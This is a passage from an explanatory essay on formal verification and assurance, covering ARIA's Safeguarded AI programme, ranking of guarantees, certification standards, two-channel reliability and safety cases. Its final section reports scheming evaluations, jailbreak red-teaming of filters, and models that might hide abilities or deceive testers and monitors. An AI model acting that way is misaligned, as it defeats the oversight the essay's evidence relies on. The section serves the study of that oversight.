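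One proposal for handling concepts that are hard to define is to specify the behaviour of the whole system instead of its parts. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, but the rule that a car must not hit anyone is fairly clear. Another is to forbid more than is harmful, as when an engineer keeps a reactor well below its dangerous temperature. A specification can also include a neural network that has learned a concept from people's judgements. This allows specifications to use concepts that nobody can write down, but the guarantee then depends on the network being right.

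They also propose narrower tasks, such as computers that nobody can log in to without the correct credentials, AI chips that work only in approved places, and DNA synthesizers that cannot make certain pathogens. In a comment published with Dickson's essay, a reader complains that it criticizes a much harder task, proving that arbitrary DNA is safe. The complaint is only partly fair, because Dalrymple and colleagues also describe an AI that would verify whether the risk from any given sequence is below a set limit. Hatfield-Dodds thinks proving that DNA is safe for humans is wildly beyond current science.

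A synthesizer could instead accept only sequences that a safety board has approved. The proof would then concern the machine's software and hardware, and the board would make the biological judgement. However, scientists could not make even a harmless new sequence until the board approved it.

The buyer of such a synthesizer would also have to know that the proof describes that particular machine. Dickson argues that this would take intensive, continuous physical inspection, since a hidden circuit could bypass the verified software. Cryptographic signatures can identify the software, and hardware that erases its keys when opened can make tampering harder, but the buyer would still have to trust the manufacturer.

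### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), designed by David Dalrymple, the 2024 paper's first author. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials, and so build consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verifier, or "gatekeeper".

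ARIA funded 22 projects on the underlying theory. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes their intended output as a dissertation-length definition of languages for writing world models, specifications and certificates. The languages should support over-approximation and several kinds of uncertainty. In one applied project, a team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved.

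The programme has since dropped much of its original plan. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million effort to train specialised AI for the gatekeeper. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably gain the necessary abilities anyway. The money went to the programme's software tools. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for AI that controls physical systems, but let existing projects finish. It also made cybersecurity the programme's main application. Nora Ammann became director, replacing Dalrymple, who became a technical adviser.

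In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by helping AI agents produce verified software and models at scale. The hope is still to move on to energy, transport and medical devices, but the programme is due to end in 2027.

The new focus suits formal verification. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals, limits its claims to attacks that work by sending data to a computer. It excludes deception of staff, faulty configuration, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. Within those limits, the system model can be nearly exact. ARIA gave speed and urgency as its reasons for the change and did not say that physical systems were too hard to model. Even so, the programme has moved towards problems for which its critics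 already thought proofs were useful.

The call also addresses the critics' main point. It warns that a specification may be incomplete, that the description of possible attacks may omit real ones, and that trusted components may fail. Teams therefore work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify a component, one week for an independent team to try to break it, and one week to review the results. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives 30 November 2026 as the notification date for second-round applicants. In early December, ARIA had not yet announced the first-round winners.

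## Whether the kinds of guarantee form one scale

A single scale ranking every guarantee from weakest to strongest would make it easier for a customer to choose between a system with a proof and one with test results. Dalrymple and colleagues propose such a scale for verifiers, the part of their framework that produces evidence that an AI meets its specification. They order the levels by how much safety each would provide if implemented successfully.

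### Eleven levels of verifier

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A standard set of tests, so that people can audit the results and compare systems |
| 3 | Tests made by filling in a template at random, along with the best current automated evaluations |
| 4 | Black-box fuzzing, in which a program uses the system's earlier outputs to choose inputs that might make it fail |
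| 5 | White-box fuzzing, in which the program also uses the system's internal states |
| 6 | Probabilistic inference that would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
| 7 | The same eventual coverage, starting with the inputs where failures seem most likely |
| 8 | The same, with a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which is zero if there is a formal proof |
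| 10 | A sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read, understand and check |

Dalrymple and colleagues write that strong guarantees need level 8, 9 or 10. They consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof too long for anyone to read. By this standard, the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude released in November 2026 is no weaker for being 17 million lines long. Readability matters more for a bound that people derived by hand, since no such code has checked it.

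The order is convincing where each level includes everything in the level below and adds something, as from level 4 up to level 8 and from level 9 to level 10. The method changes between levels 3 and 4 and between levels 8 and 9, and a verifier can lose something by moving up at those points.

### Where the order breaks down

A tester at level 3 who draws 1,000 independent inputs from a fixed template and sees no failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate on such inputs is below 0.3%. A fuzzer at level 4 chooses each input based on earlier results, so its tests are not independent and the calculation behind this bound does not apply. If the fuzzer searches for large outputs from the two-unit network, it will probably find one above 0.99 much sooner than random testing would, but if it finds no failure, the tester cannot report a bound on the failure rate.

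A level 6 guarantee covers only what happens in the limit. Suppose a program reports a failure rate of zero during its first billion tests, and from then on reports the share of all tests that have failed. Its estimate converges to the true rate, as an asymptotic guarantee requires, but the first billion reports contain no information about that rate. Changing any finite number of estimates leaves the limit the same, so convergence alone doesn't show how accurate the estimate is when testing stops. Dalrymple and colleagues address this problem at level 8 by requiring a finite-time formula, but their definition of a guaranteed safe system still accepts an asymptotic guarantee.

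Even a finite-time formula can be less informative than ordinary random tests. The C version of the two-unit network, with inputs from 0 to 1,000, has 1,002,001 possible input pairs. A verifier that has checked 1,000 different pairs without finding a failure has covered about 0.1% of them, which by itself rules out only failure rates above 99.9%. With 1,000 random tests and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. Most users would prefer the random-test result, although it holds only with 95% confidence.

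A sound bound at level 9 can be useless too. In the previous section, the model that let an operator delay repairs indefinitely gave a sound upper bound of 59% on the probability of a hazard. "The probability of failure is at most 100%" is a sound bound for any system.

The ranking also ignores what the guarantee is about. Suppose engineers prove that the event log of a car's emergency braking program never outgrows its allotted memory, and also run 4.6 million independent tests with pedestrians in the road, in which the car stops every time. The proof is at level 9 and the tests are at level 3, but the tests matter far more to pedestrians because they show with 99% confidence that the car fails to stop in fewer than one in a million such scenes.

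Dalrymple and colleagues could reply that they rate specifications and world models separately, so the proof about the log would get a low rating for its specification. That is fair, but it replaces one scale with three. If one system has the better verifier and another the better specification, the ratings do not determine which is safer. The eleven levels are most useful for comparing verifiers that check the same specification in the same world model, and even then a user needs to look at the numbers the verifiers produce.

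### Guarantees of different kinds

In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, published in October 2026, Puxue Tan of Queen's University Belfast denies that guarantees form a total order, meaning a ranking in which any two can be compared. The paper divides an engineering project into units of work and gives each unit a rule about AI. Some rules keep AI-produced results out entirely. Others let them in through one of three kinds of gate, each with its own guarantee:

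- With a deterministic gate, a program checks each result, and every accepted result meets the formal specification if the program is sound.
- With a statistical gate, at most a fraction α of the accepted results violate the specification, and the gate accepts at least a fraction c of all results. Both hold with a stated confidence for a stated population of tasks.
- With a human gate, nobody releases an AI's result until an authorized person has accepted it on the record.

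The human gate guarantees that a procedure is followed but does not limit how often the person is wrong. The statistical guarantee includes a minimum acceptance rate because a gate could otherwise avoid accepting bad results by rejecting everything.

Tan tried the framework on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing. An AI-written program for the part's geometry passed all 23 deterministic checks. The calculated stresses looked favourable, but there was too little evidence that they would stay the same if the calculation divided the part into smaller pieces, so the stress criteria went to an engineer for judgement. A single grade would not describe both the geometry result and the stress result well.

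The paper supports one comparison between the kinds of guarantee. If a deterministic gate and a statistical gate use the same formal specification, and the deterministic checker is sound, then the deterministic gate accepts no results that violate the specification, so it meets any limit α on errors. It may still fail to meet the minimum acceptance rate, because a sound checker can reject most correct results.

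Suppose an AI writes versions of the two-unit network, and the specification is that the output never exceeds 1. A deterministic gate that uses interval arithmetic accepts no bad program, but it also rejects every correct program written in the usual form, because it can only prove a bound of 2. A statistical gate might accept any program that passes 1,000 random tests, which makes it useful because it accepts the correct programs that the first gate rejects. If engineers examine 299 independently chosen programs that passed and find that all of them meet the specification, they can be 95% confident that at most 1% of accepted programs violate it.

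The comparison does not extend to gates with different specifications. An accepted result can satisfy a formal specification and still fail the actual requirement, as the broken C program does when it keeps within its bound by always returning 0. The paper calls the probability of this γ, and writes η for the probability that an accepted result violates the formal specification. The share of accepted results that fail the requirement is then at most

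η + γ.

Suppose a deterministic gate checks a narrow specification, with η = 0 and γ = 5%, while a statistical gate checks a broader one, with η = 1% and γ = 0.5%. Up to 5% of the deterministic gate's results can be wrong, compared with up to 1.5% of the statistical gate's.

This calculation ranks two particular gates by error rate, but it does not put proofs and statistics in general on a single scale. It also requires a population of similar tasks and an estimate of γ, though the paper says γ may be difficult or impossible to estimate exactly. A one-off decision would require a subjective probability, which the paper declines to supply.

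### What can still be ranked

Some guarantees can be ranked without estimating any probabilities. Write a guarantee as "if the assumptions A are true, then the claim C is true". One guarantee, with A₁ and C₁, is at least as strong as another, with A₂ and C₂, when

A₂ implies A₁, and C₁ implies C₂.

A stronger guarantee establishes at least as much as a weaker one and requires no extra assumptions. This gives a partial order, which ranks some pairs of guarantees but not others.

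| One guarantee | Another guarantee | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that f(x, y) never exceeds 1 | Proof that f(x, y) never exceeds 2, with the same assumptions | The first is stronger |
| Proof that a classifier's answer is stable within 8/255 of an image | Proof for the same classifier and image within 2/255 | The first is stronger |
| Proof that f(x, y) never exceeds 1 | Bound of 0.3% on how often the running program's output exceeds 1, from 1,000 random tests | Neither |
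| Proof that a model's accuracy is at least 90% | Heuristic estimate that its accuracy is 99% | Neither |
| Computational proof that Signal's handshake is secret from attackers with ordinary computers | Symbolic proof that it is secret from attackers with quantum computers | Neither |

The pair in the third row has no ranking, even though "never" implies "less than 0.3% of the time", because the proof is about the formula and the tests ran the program. Anyone who applies the proof to the program must assume that the program computes the formula. The tester doesn't need that assumption, but must assume that the test inputs were independent and resemble the inputs in use. If a programming mistake sent outputs above 1 half the time, the proof would still be valid, but the tests would almost certainly reveal the mistake. The proof is stronger if both users assume that the program computes the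 formula.

The same caution applies to the comparison in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, because the deterministic gate has no errors only if its checker is sound. Where nobody has proved soundness, the paper treats it as an engineering assumption supported by evidence such as tests and reviews.

Comparing guarantees in this way requires writing down their assumptions, and researchers often leave some out. When neither of two guarantees is stronger, an engineer can often obtain both. A proof together with tests is at least as strong as either alone.

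### Whether assurance has degrees

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, reject scales for a different reason, arguing that assurance has no degrees. They fix a formal system, such as the logic of a proof assistant. The system must be consistent, because an inconsistent one proves every statement, and a program must be able to decide whether something is a proof in it. They call a statement assured if a derivation of it in that system is available. A derivation is either available or not, so on this definition a statement cannot be partly assured.

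Safety claims require a derivation because of their logical form. "This program is safe" means that, for every input x and every number of steps s, running the program on x for s steps causes no violation. Logicians call a claim of this form Π₁. The claim that a violation exists is Σ₁, and one failing run establishes it. Passed tests establish the Π₁ claim only if they are known to cover every combination of x and s.

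This usefully corrects the idea that a large number of tests gradually becomes a proof. But the definition also groups together some very different situations. Suppose one tester of the C program has checked all but one of its 1,002,001 input pairs, and another has checked none. Neither has a derivation that the program is safe, so its safety is equally unassured in both cases. Yet the first tester can derive that at most one pair fails, which would satisfy many users. So even under Kang and Kim's definition, evidence can differ in strength, because it can support stronger or weaker statements.

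A more serious difficulty is that doubts remain after a proof, and these doubts do come in degrees. Kang and Kim themselves list four conditions that a proof of safety needs but does not establish:

- The checker accepts only real derivations.
- The formal system is consistent.
- The definitions express what people mean by "safe".
- The mathematical model fits the deployed system.

The first condition affects whether anyone can know that a statement is assured in their sense. For example, two kernels accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. A derivation either exists or does not, but people can have better or worse evidence about whether it does.

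Kang and Kim argue that if a proof system is consistent, any safety claim it proves is true of the model. Suppose the system proves that a program is safe, but some run causes a violation. That run is a finite calculation, so the system can also prove that the violation occurs. It then proves both a statement and its negation, which a consistent system cannot do. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so support for its consistency must come from outside the system. Kang and Kim argue that a proof still helps, because it replaces an untested claim about one new program with "a better one", the consistency of a system that mathematicians have studied for a century. But if one unproved claim can be better supported than another, people can have more or less reason to rely on a proof.

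The last two conditions concern the specification and the model, and the evidence for these also varies. Experts may have debated a definition in the specification for decades, or an AI system may have written it last week. Engineers may have compared a model of a car's brakes with real stops only on dry roads, or also on wet and icy ones. Two flawless proofs can therefore justify very different levels of confidence in the systems people use.

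The disagreement is therefore partly about definitions. Kang and Kim's definition describes an all-or-nothing relation between a statement and a formal system. Assurance in the sense of justified confidence that a claim is true of the system in use can be stronger or weaker, and Kang and Kim accept that a proof does not make a deployed system absolutely safe.

### Levels that grade the evaluation

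Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, defines a widely used scale of seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs). The scale avoids some of the problems above by measuring how demanding the evaluation is. Each level specifies the documents a developer must supply and how thoroughly evaluators must examine the product. The last column of the table shows how capable an attacker the evaluators must consider when they look for vulnerabilities.

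| Level | Name | Main additions | Attacker's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Independent tests and a search for publicly known vulnerabilities | Not specified |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | A basic design, evidence of the developer's own tests, and a vulnerability analysis | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller test coverage and controls on the development environment | Basic |
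| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | A more detailed design and the implementation of the security functions, such as source code | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Semi-formal design descriptions and a more structured architecture | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | A formal model of selected security policies | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | A formal high-level design, and independent confirmation of all the developer's test results | High |

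These seven standard levels form an order, because each requires at least as much as the one below in every category of evidence and more in some. Developers may also add requirements to a level, and the result may not fit the order. For example, if they combine EAL4 with the most demanding vulnerability analysis, evaluators consider more capable attackers than EAL5 requires but see a less formal design, so neither evaluation is more rigorous in every respect.

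Cost also shapes the scale. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), describes the levels as balancing assurance against the cost and feasibility of obtaining it. Common Criteria lists EAL4 as the highest level likely to be economically feasible for an existing product line, and EAL7 as practical only for products with narrow security functions that suit extensive formal analysis. A product may therefore reach the top level partly because its security functions are narrow.

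Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs) grade how rigorously a product was evaluated, but its security also depends on what the evaluators were asked to check. A document called the Security Target sets this out, and it differs from product to product. A higher EAL therefore does not mean that a product is more secure, as TechTarget's *Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL)* (2014) points out.

Much of the evidence in an evaluation consists of documents about how the developer designed and built the product, but the 2022 standard also requires independent functional and penetration tests, even at EAL1. Paller's claim in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) that evaluators are "testing the paperwork" and not the product is therefore too strong as a criticism of that standard.

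An assurance level can mislead on its own. Microsoft obtained an EAL4 rating for Windows 2000, measured against the Controlled Access Protection Profile (CAPP), a set of requirements that assumes well-managed, non-hostile users and protects only against accidental or casual attempts to break security. Someone who saw only "EAL4" might have thought the rating covered determined attackers on the internet. METU OpenCourseWare's *Data Protection and Security* recommends writing the rating as "CAPP/EAL4", which lets a buyer see both what the evaluators checked and how thoroughly.

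## Combining guarantees in certification and safety cases

A car's emergency braking system might contain a control program backed by a proof, a camera network tested on random scenes, and brakes whose performance is assumed from the manufacturer's claims. Whoever approves the car must combine these guarantees into one conclusion about the whole system, which requires some arithmetic and an argument that the guarantees fit together.

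### Adding and multiplying failure rates

When a system needs every part to work, the probability that at least one part fails is at most the sum of their separate failure probabilities. If each of 1,000 steps fails with probability at most 1 in 10,000, the chance that something goes wrong is at most

1,000 × 1/10,000 = 10%.

This rule, the union bound, holds however the failures are related. If each step has exactly a 0.01% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 9.5% when the failures are independent and only 0.01% when all the steps always fail together. A proved step adds nothing to the sum as long as the proof's assumptions are true, but an engineer who gives one of those assumptions a 1% chance of being false must add that 1%.

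Doubts about test results add up in the same way. Suppose testers bound the failure rates of 20 parts, each with 95% confidence. If the tests are independent, all 20 bounds may be correct only 36% of the time. To be 95% confident in the whole set, the testers need 99.75% confidence for each part, which takes about twice as many failure-free tests.

A backup can make a system much more reliable than any of its parts. But engineers can multiply the failure rates of two programs only if the failures are independent, and Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that separately written programs often fail together.

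Suppose 1% of situations are hard, and each of two programs independently fails in 10% of the hard ones and in none of the others. Each program then fails in one in 1,000 situations, and both fail together in 1% × 10% × 10% of situations, or one in 10,000. This is a hundred times the rate of one in a million that comes from multiplying their overall failure rates.

### A tested channel with a simpler, verified backup

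Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which engineers can multiply probabilities. The case came from the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no errors. Its developers had to show only that it would fail on at most one in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor needs to shut down). The backup is hard-wired and simple enough that it might have no design faults.

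A channel is "perfect" in this theory if its design never causes a dangerous failure, however long it operates. Write p_A for the probability that the main channel fails on a random demand, and p_B for the probability that the backup is not perfect. The system can fail only if the main channel fails and the backup is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect backup fails every time the main channel does, which gives

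P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B.

The probabilities can be multiplied here because the backup's design fixes whether the backup is perfect. A hard demand makes the main channel more likely to fail, but it cannot introduce a fault into the backup.

The result applies only if either channel can make the system safe on its own and the two share almost nothing. A valid proof doesn't establish perfection, because the specification may be wrong. A proof, a simple design and a clean test record are evidence that p_B is small. If the final assessment reveals a dangerous fault in the backup, the claim of perfection fails and the developers have to replace the whole channel.

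The formula also treats p_A and p_B as known numbers, whereas assessors only have beliefs about them, and these can be linked. An assessor who sees the main channel fail a test may suspect that the developers misunderstood the safety requirements, which would affect the backup too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C for anything that could defeat both channels, and the bound becomes

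C + p_A × p_B.

In their example, C is 1 in 100,000, p_A is 1 in 1,000 and p_B is 1 in 100. The product of p_A and p_B is also 1 in 100,000, so the system fails on at most about 2 in 100,000 demands, fifty times better than the main channel alone. They chose a cautious value for p_B and admit that nobody had experience assessing such probabilities.

Improving the channels soon stops helping. If p_A and p_B both fell to 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be just over 1 in 100,000 because of C. British guidance for civil nuclear systems recommends against claiming a common-cause figure below 1 in 100,000, so this method cannot support a much stricter target unless someone can justify a smaller C.

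A backup that can act alone can also act when it shouldn't, but trying to prevent false alarms may weaken the protection. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe for lack of fuel, although other tanks held plenty. The computer controlling the fuel pumps calculated the right commands but could not transmit them. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that checking a component against its own requirements has little benefit, because those requirements may contain the mistake. A monitor should check properties closer to the safety of the whole aircraft.

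### Combining proofs and tests of learned parts

Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, present software that keeps track of mixed evidence about machines with learned parts. The user writes a contract for each part, stating what it guarantees if its surroundings meet certain assumptions. A contract may rest on a Lean proof, on simulated tests, or on an assumption the user accepts. If one contract holds with probability at least p₁ and another with probability at least p₂, the union bound implies that both hold with probability at least

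p₁ + p₂ − 1.

In the main example, a simulated car has to keep a safe distance from the car ahead. A radar, a laser and a camera each estimate the distance, and the system uses the middle value. The radar's maker guarantees that the radar is accurate if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker guarantees that the laser is accurate if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. When both conditions hold, the middle value is accurate however wrong the camera is, because it is either one of the two accurate readings or a number between them.

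The researchers proved this in Lean, and also proved that the control program brakes when the measured distance is too short. The favourable conditions made up 35% of the simulated situations, so all the testing time could go to the other 65%. After eight hours, the combined evidence showed that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of situations, with 99.8% confidence. Testing the whole system for the same time gave a lower bound of 91.55%.

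In a second example, a drone flying along a wall, the figures were 99.81% and 99.61%. The bound on the failure rate fell by about half because proofs and accepted assumptions covered 53% of situations, which left about twice as much testing time for each of the rest. People took a long time to write the proofs for the car, but Claude Code wrote those for the drone in a few minutes.

The method treats its pieces of evidence as independent, but this makes almost no difference in the car example, where simply adding up the doubts about each piece also gives 99.8% confidence. The sensor makers' guarantees matter far more, because nobody simulated the 35% of situations they cover. If the guarantees were false there, the car could fail in more than a third of all situations. Vin and colleagues also leave open how well the simulator matches real roads.

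### How aviation regulators use proof

DO-178C, the main standard for civil aircraft software since 2011, assigns each program a level based on the worst effect its failure could have.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Number of objectives | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect its decision by itself |
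| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | No requirement |

The objectives in DO-178C are tasks such as tracing the code back to requirements. At higher levels, someone other than the developer has to check more of the work. Like the Common Criteria, the standard grades the work that went into a product and does not convert a level into a failure rate.

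Littlewood and Rushby suggest linking development work to failure rate by treating the work as evidence that a program is perfect. The program's failure rate is then the probability that it is imperfect multiplied by the rate at which it would fail if it were. If the probability were 1 in 1,000 and the rate were one failure in a million hours, the result would be one failure in a billion hours. Testing can help estimate the rate for an imperfect program, but the probability of imperfection has to come from judgement about the development work and the record of similar software.

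DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with theorem proving, model checking or abstract interpretation. They must justify every assumption and show that their method is sound. If they prove a property of the source code, they must also show that compilation preserves it. Some tests on the real hardware are still necessary. Developers who replace tests with proofs must show that the requirements are complete and that the program contains no unintended code or data flows, instead of measuring how much code the tests exercised. Airbus had already replaced tests of individual functions with proofs in some A380 software before the supplement existed.

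### Integrity levels in industry

The industrial standard IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels. For a protective function that operates at most once a year, level 1 requires an average probability of failure below 1 in 10. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so level 4 requires less than 1 in 10,000. For functions in constant use, the limit is one failure in 100,000 hours at level 1 and one in 100 million hours at level 4.

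Software developers mostly show that they have reached a level by using the techniques the standard lists for it, rather than by measuring a failure rate. The 2010 edition makes no recommendation about formal proof at level 1, recommends it at levels 2 and 3, and highly recommends it at level 4. Developers can omit a highly recommended technique if they explain why, so even the top level does not strictly require a proof.

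### Aviation standards for machine learning

These standards assume that people design a program from its requirements and can trace each piece of code back to them. *ARP6983 / ED-324* will be the first industry standard for machine learning in aircraft. In slides about the draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE explain why trained networks do not fit this assumption. Their design comes from data, people cannot directly understand it, and its details do not trace back to what the system is supposed to do.

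Measuring code coverage does not help much either. For the two-unit network, one test with x = 0.7 and y = 0.2 runs the ReLU function once with a positive number and once with a negative one. That covers every decision in the code, which is enough for level A. A network with a million units runs the same function more often, so it needs hardly any more tests to reach full coverage.

In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. According to the 2025 slides, the first edition covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change after training. It also covers nothing above level C, so developers could not use it for a network whose own failure might be hazardous or catastrophic. They might still use a network in a more critical system if a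 conventional monitor limits the harm the network can do.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing the corresponding regulations. Its first proposal, from November 2025, sets out general requirements for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA expects these requirements to maintain the current level of safety. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the comment period closed in March and that the agency had not responded by September. A second proposal will apply the requirements to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and on automation that may operate with nobody present.

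In a summary for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) said it expects developers to show that their data represents the conditions of use, that the system works within a declared range of conditions, and that it handles new and perturbed inputs. Developers must also monitor the system in service. Most of this evidence is statistical. The 2025 paper *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* reports the criticism that some of EASA's objectives can be verified only by experiment and that others cannot be verified at all.

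EASA is less strict about AI tools whose results are checked completely and independently, and such tools may need no separate approval. By that reasoning, an AI system that writes proofs for a trusted kernel to check would need much less scrutiny than one that flies the aircraft.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument from evidence to a claim about a system. If the claim is about safety, the argument is usually called a safety case. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. An assurance case divides its main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly.

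Suppose the two-unit network controls how far a valve opens, and the main claim is that the valve never lets through enough pressure to burst a pipe. The case could rest on four smaller claims:

- The function f never exceeds 1, which has a proof.
- The program in use computes f, which engineers have tested.
- The inputs are always between 0 and 1, because the program rejects any others.
- The pipe can withstand the pressure when the output is 1, which engineers have measured.

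If all four are true, the main claim follows. Laying out the argument shows reviewers how much depends on things other than the proof, but not how much each kind of evidence is worth. Shaw complains that software engineers have never developed a systematic understanding of the relative merits of their methods.

People writing a safety case can also end up defending a conclusion they already hold. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe.

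### Whether to put numbers on confidence

If reviewers are 99% sure of each of the four claims about the valve, they can be at least 96% sure of the main claim, by the union bound. But an assurance case for a large system may contain hundreds of claims. With 200 claims at 99% each, the union bound gives no confidence, and multiplying the probabilities gives only 13%. The result depends partly on how finely the writers divided the argument. Worse, forgetting a claim raises the calculated confidence. If the writers left out the strength of the pipe, the figure for the valve would rise from 96% to 97%.

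In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed methods for calculating confidence in assurance cases and showed that the methods could give implausible results. They wanted much more evidence that the methods work before anyone relied on them to approve a critical system.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby take a middle position in Assurance 2.0, an approach they have developed since 2020. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), they deny that a single number can express confidence in a case. Reviewers first check whether the argument is logically sound, meaning that the smaller claims imply the main one. They also look for "defeaters", reasons the argument might fail, such as corrosion in a pipe. The people who wrote the case must either answer each defeater or record it as a remaining doubt and explain why the risk is acceptable.

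Probabilities help mainly in weighing individual pieces of evidence. Reviewers compare how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. For example, a program that fails 1% of the time has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing 1,000 random tests, so passing them all is strong evidence against that failure rate. But a program that fails once in 100,000 runs would pass all 1,000 tests 99% of the time, so passing is very weak evidence that a program is perfect. Assurance 2.0 also lets reviewers carry probabilities through the whole argument, but a high final probability does not make up for unsound logic.

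This order of work addresses the problem of the forgotten claim, since a search for defeaters might reveal a claim that a calculation never would. But a regulator with a numerical target still needs a figure for the doubts that remain, and any such figure, like Littlewood and Rushby's C, depends partly on judgement.

### What AI developers' safety cases contain

AI developers have begun to publish similar arguments about their models. Some argue that a model is not capable enough to cause a particular harm. In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed such an argument about scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. They used 5 tests of whether a model can get around oversight and 11 of whether it understands its own situation. None of the leading models they tested showed a worrying level of either ability.

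For more capable models, the argument shifts to safeguards. In early 2025 Anthropic tested filters against 10,000 computer-generated attempts to get dangerous information from a model, and the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. People also spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an early version without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on all the forbidden questions. But during a week of public testing, someone found one against a later version that refused fewer harmless requests. Hours of failed attacks are weaker evidence than the same number of random tests, because the next attacker may be more skilful or try something new.

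Anthropic's October 2025 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4 combines several kinds of evidence to conclude that the risk of the model's own actions contributing to a catastrophe is very low but not completely negligible. METR, an evaluation organization, reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion, though not with every argument for it. A February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 gave a similar rating.

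| Evidence in the developers' reports | Claim it supports | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of dangerous abilities | The model cannot cause the harm | Better prompting or tools, or a model that hides its abilities |
| Simulated situations that tempt the model to misbehave | The model is not inclined to cause harm | A model that recognises the tests |
| Attacks on filters and other safeguards | People cannot misuse the model easily | New methods of attack |
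| Records of monitoring and limits on access | Someone would notice or stop harmful actions | Actions that monitors miss |
| Outside reviews | The argument is reasonable | Reviewers who see only part of the evidence |

These reports contain no formal proof about how the model behaves, and their conclusions are usually in words such as "very low". They would be hard to quantify because the pieces of evidence can fail together. Suppose a developer has three arguments that a model is safe, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance that all three are wrong would be 1 in 1,000. But if there is a 5% chance that the model can deceive both its testers and its monitors, the chance that all three are wrong is at least 5%. That 5% has the same role as C in the reactor example, and adding a fourth argument of the same kind would not reduce it.

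A proof about the software around the model could give more independent support. For example, engineers might prove that a small program blocks every network connection except those on an approved list. Such a program could be simple enough to be "possibly perfect" in Littlewood and Rushby's sense, and the proof would hold even if the model had deceived its testers. The program would not prevent harm that passes through an approved connection, such as dangerous instructions in an answer to a user.
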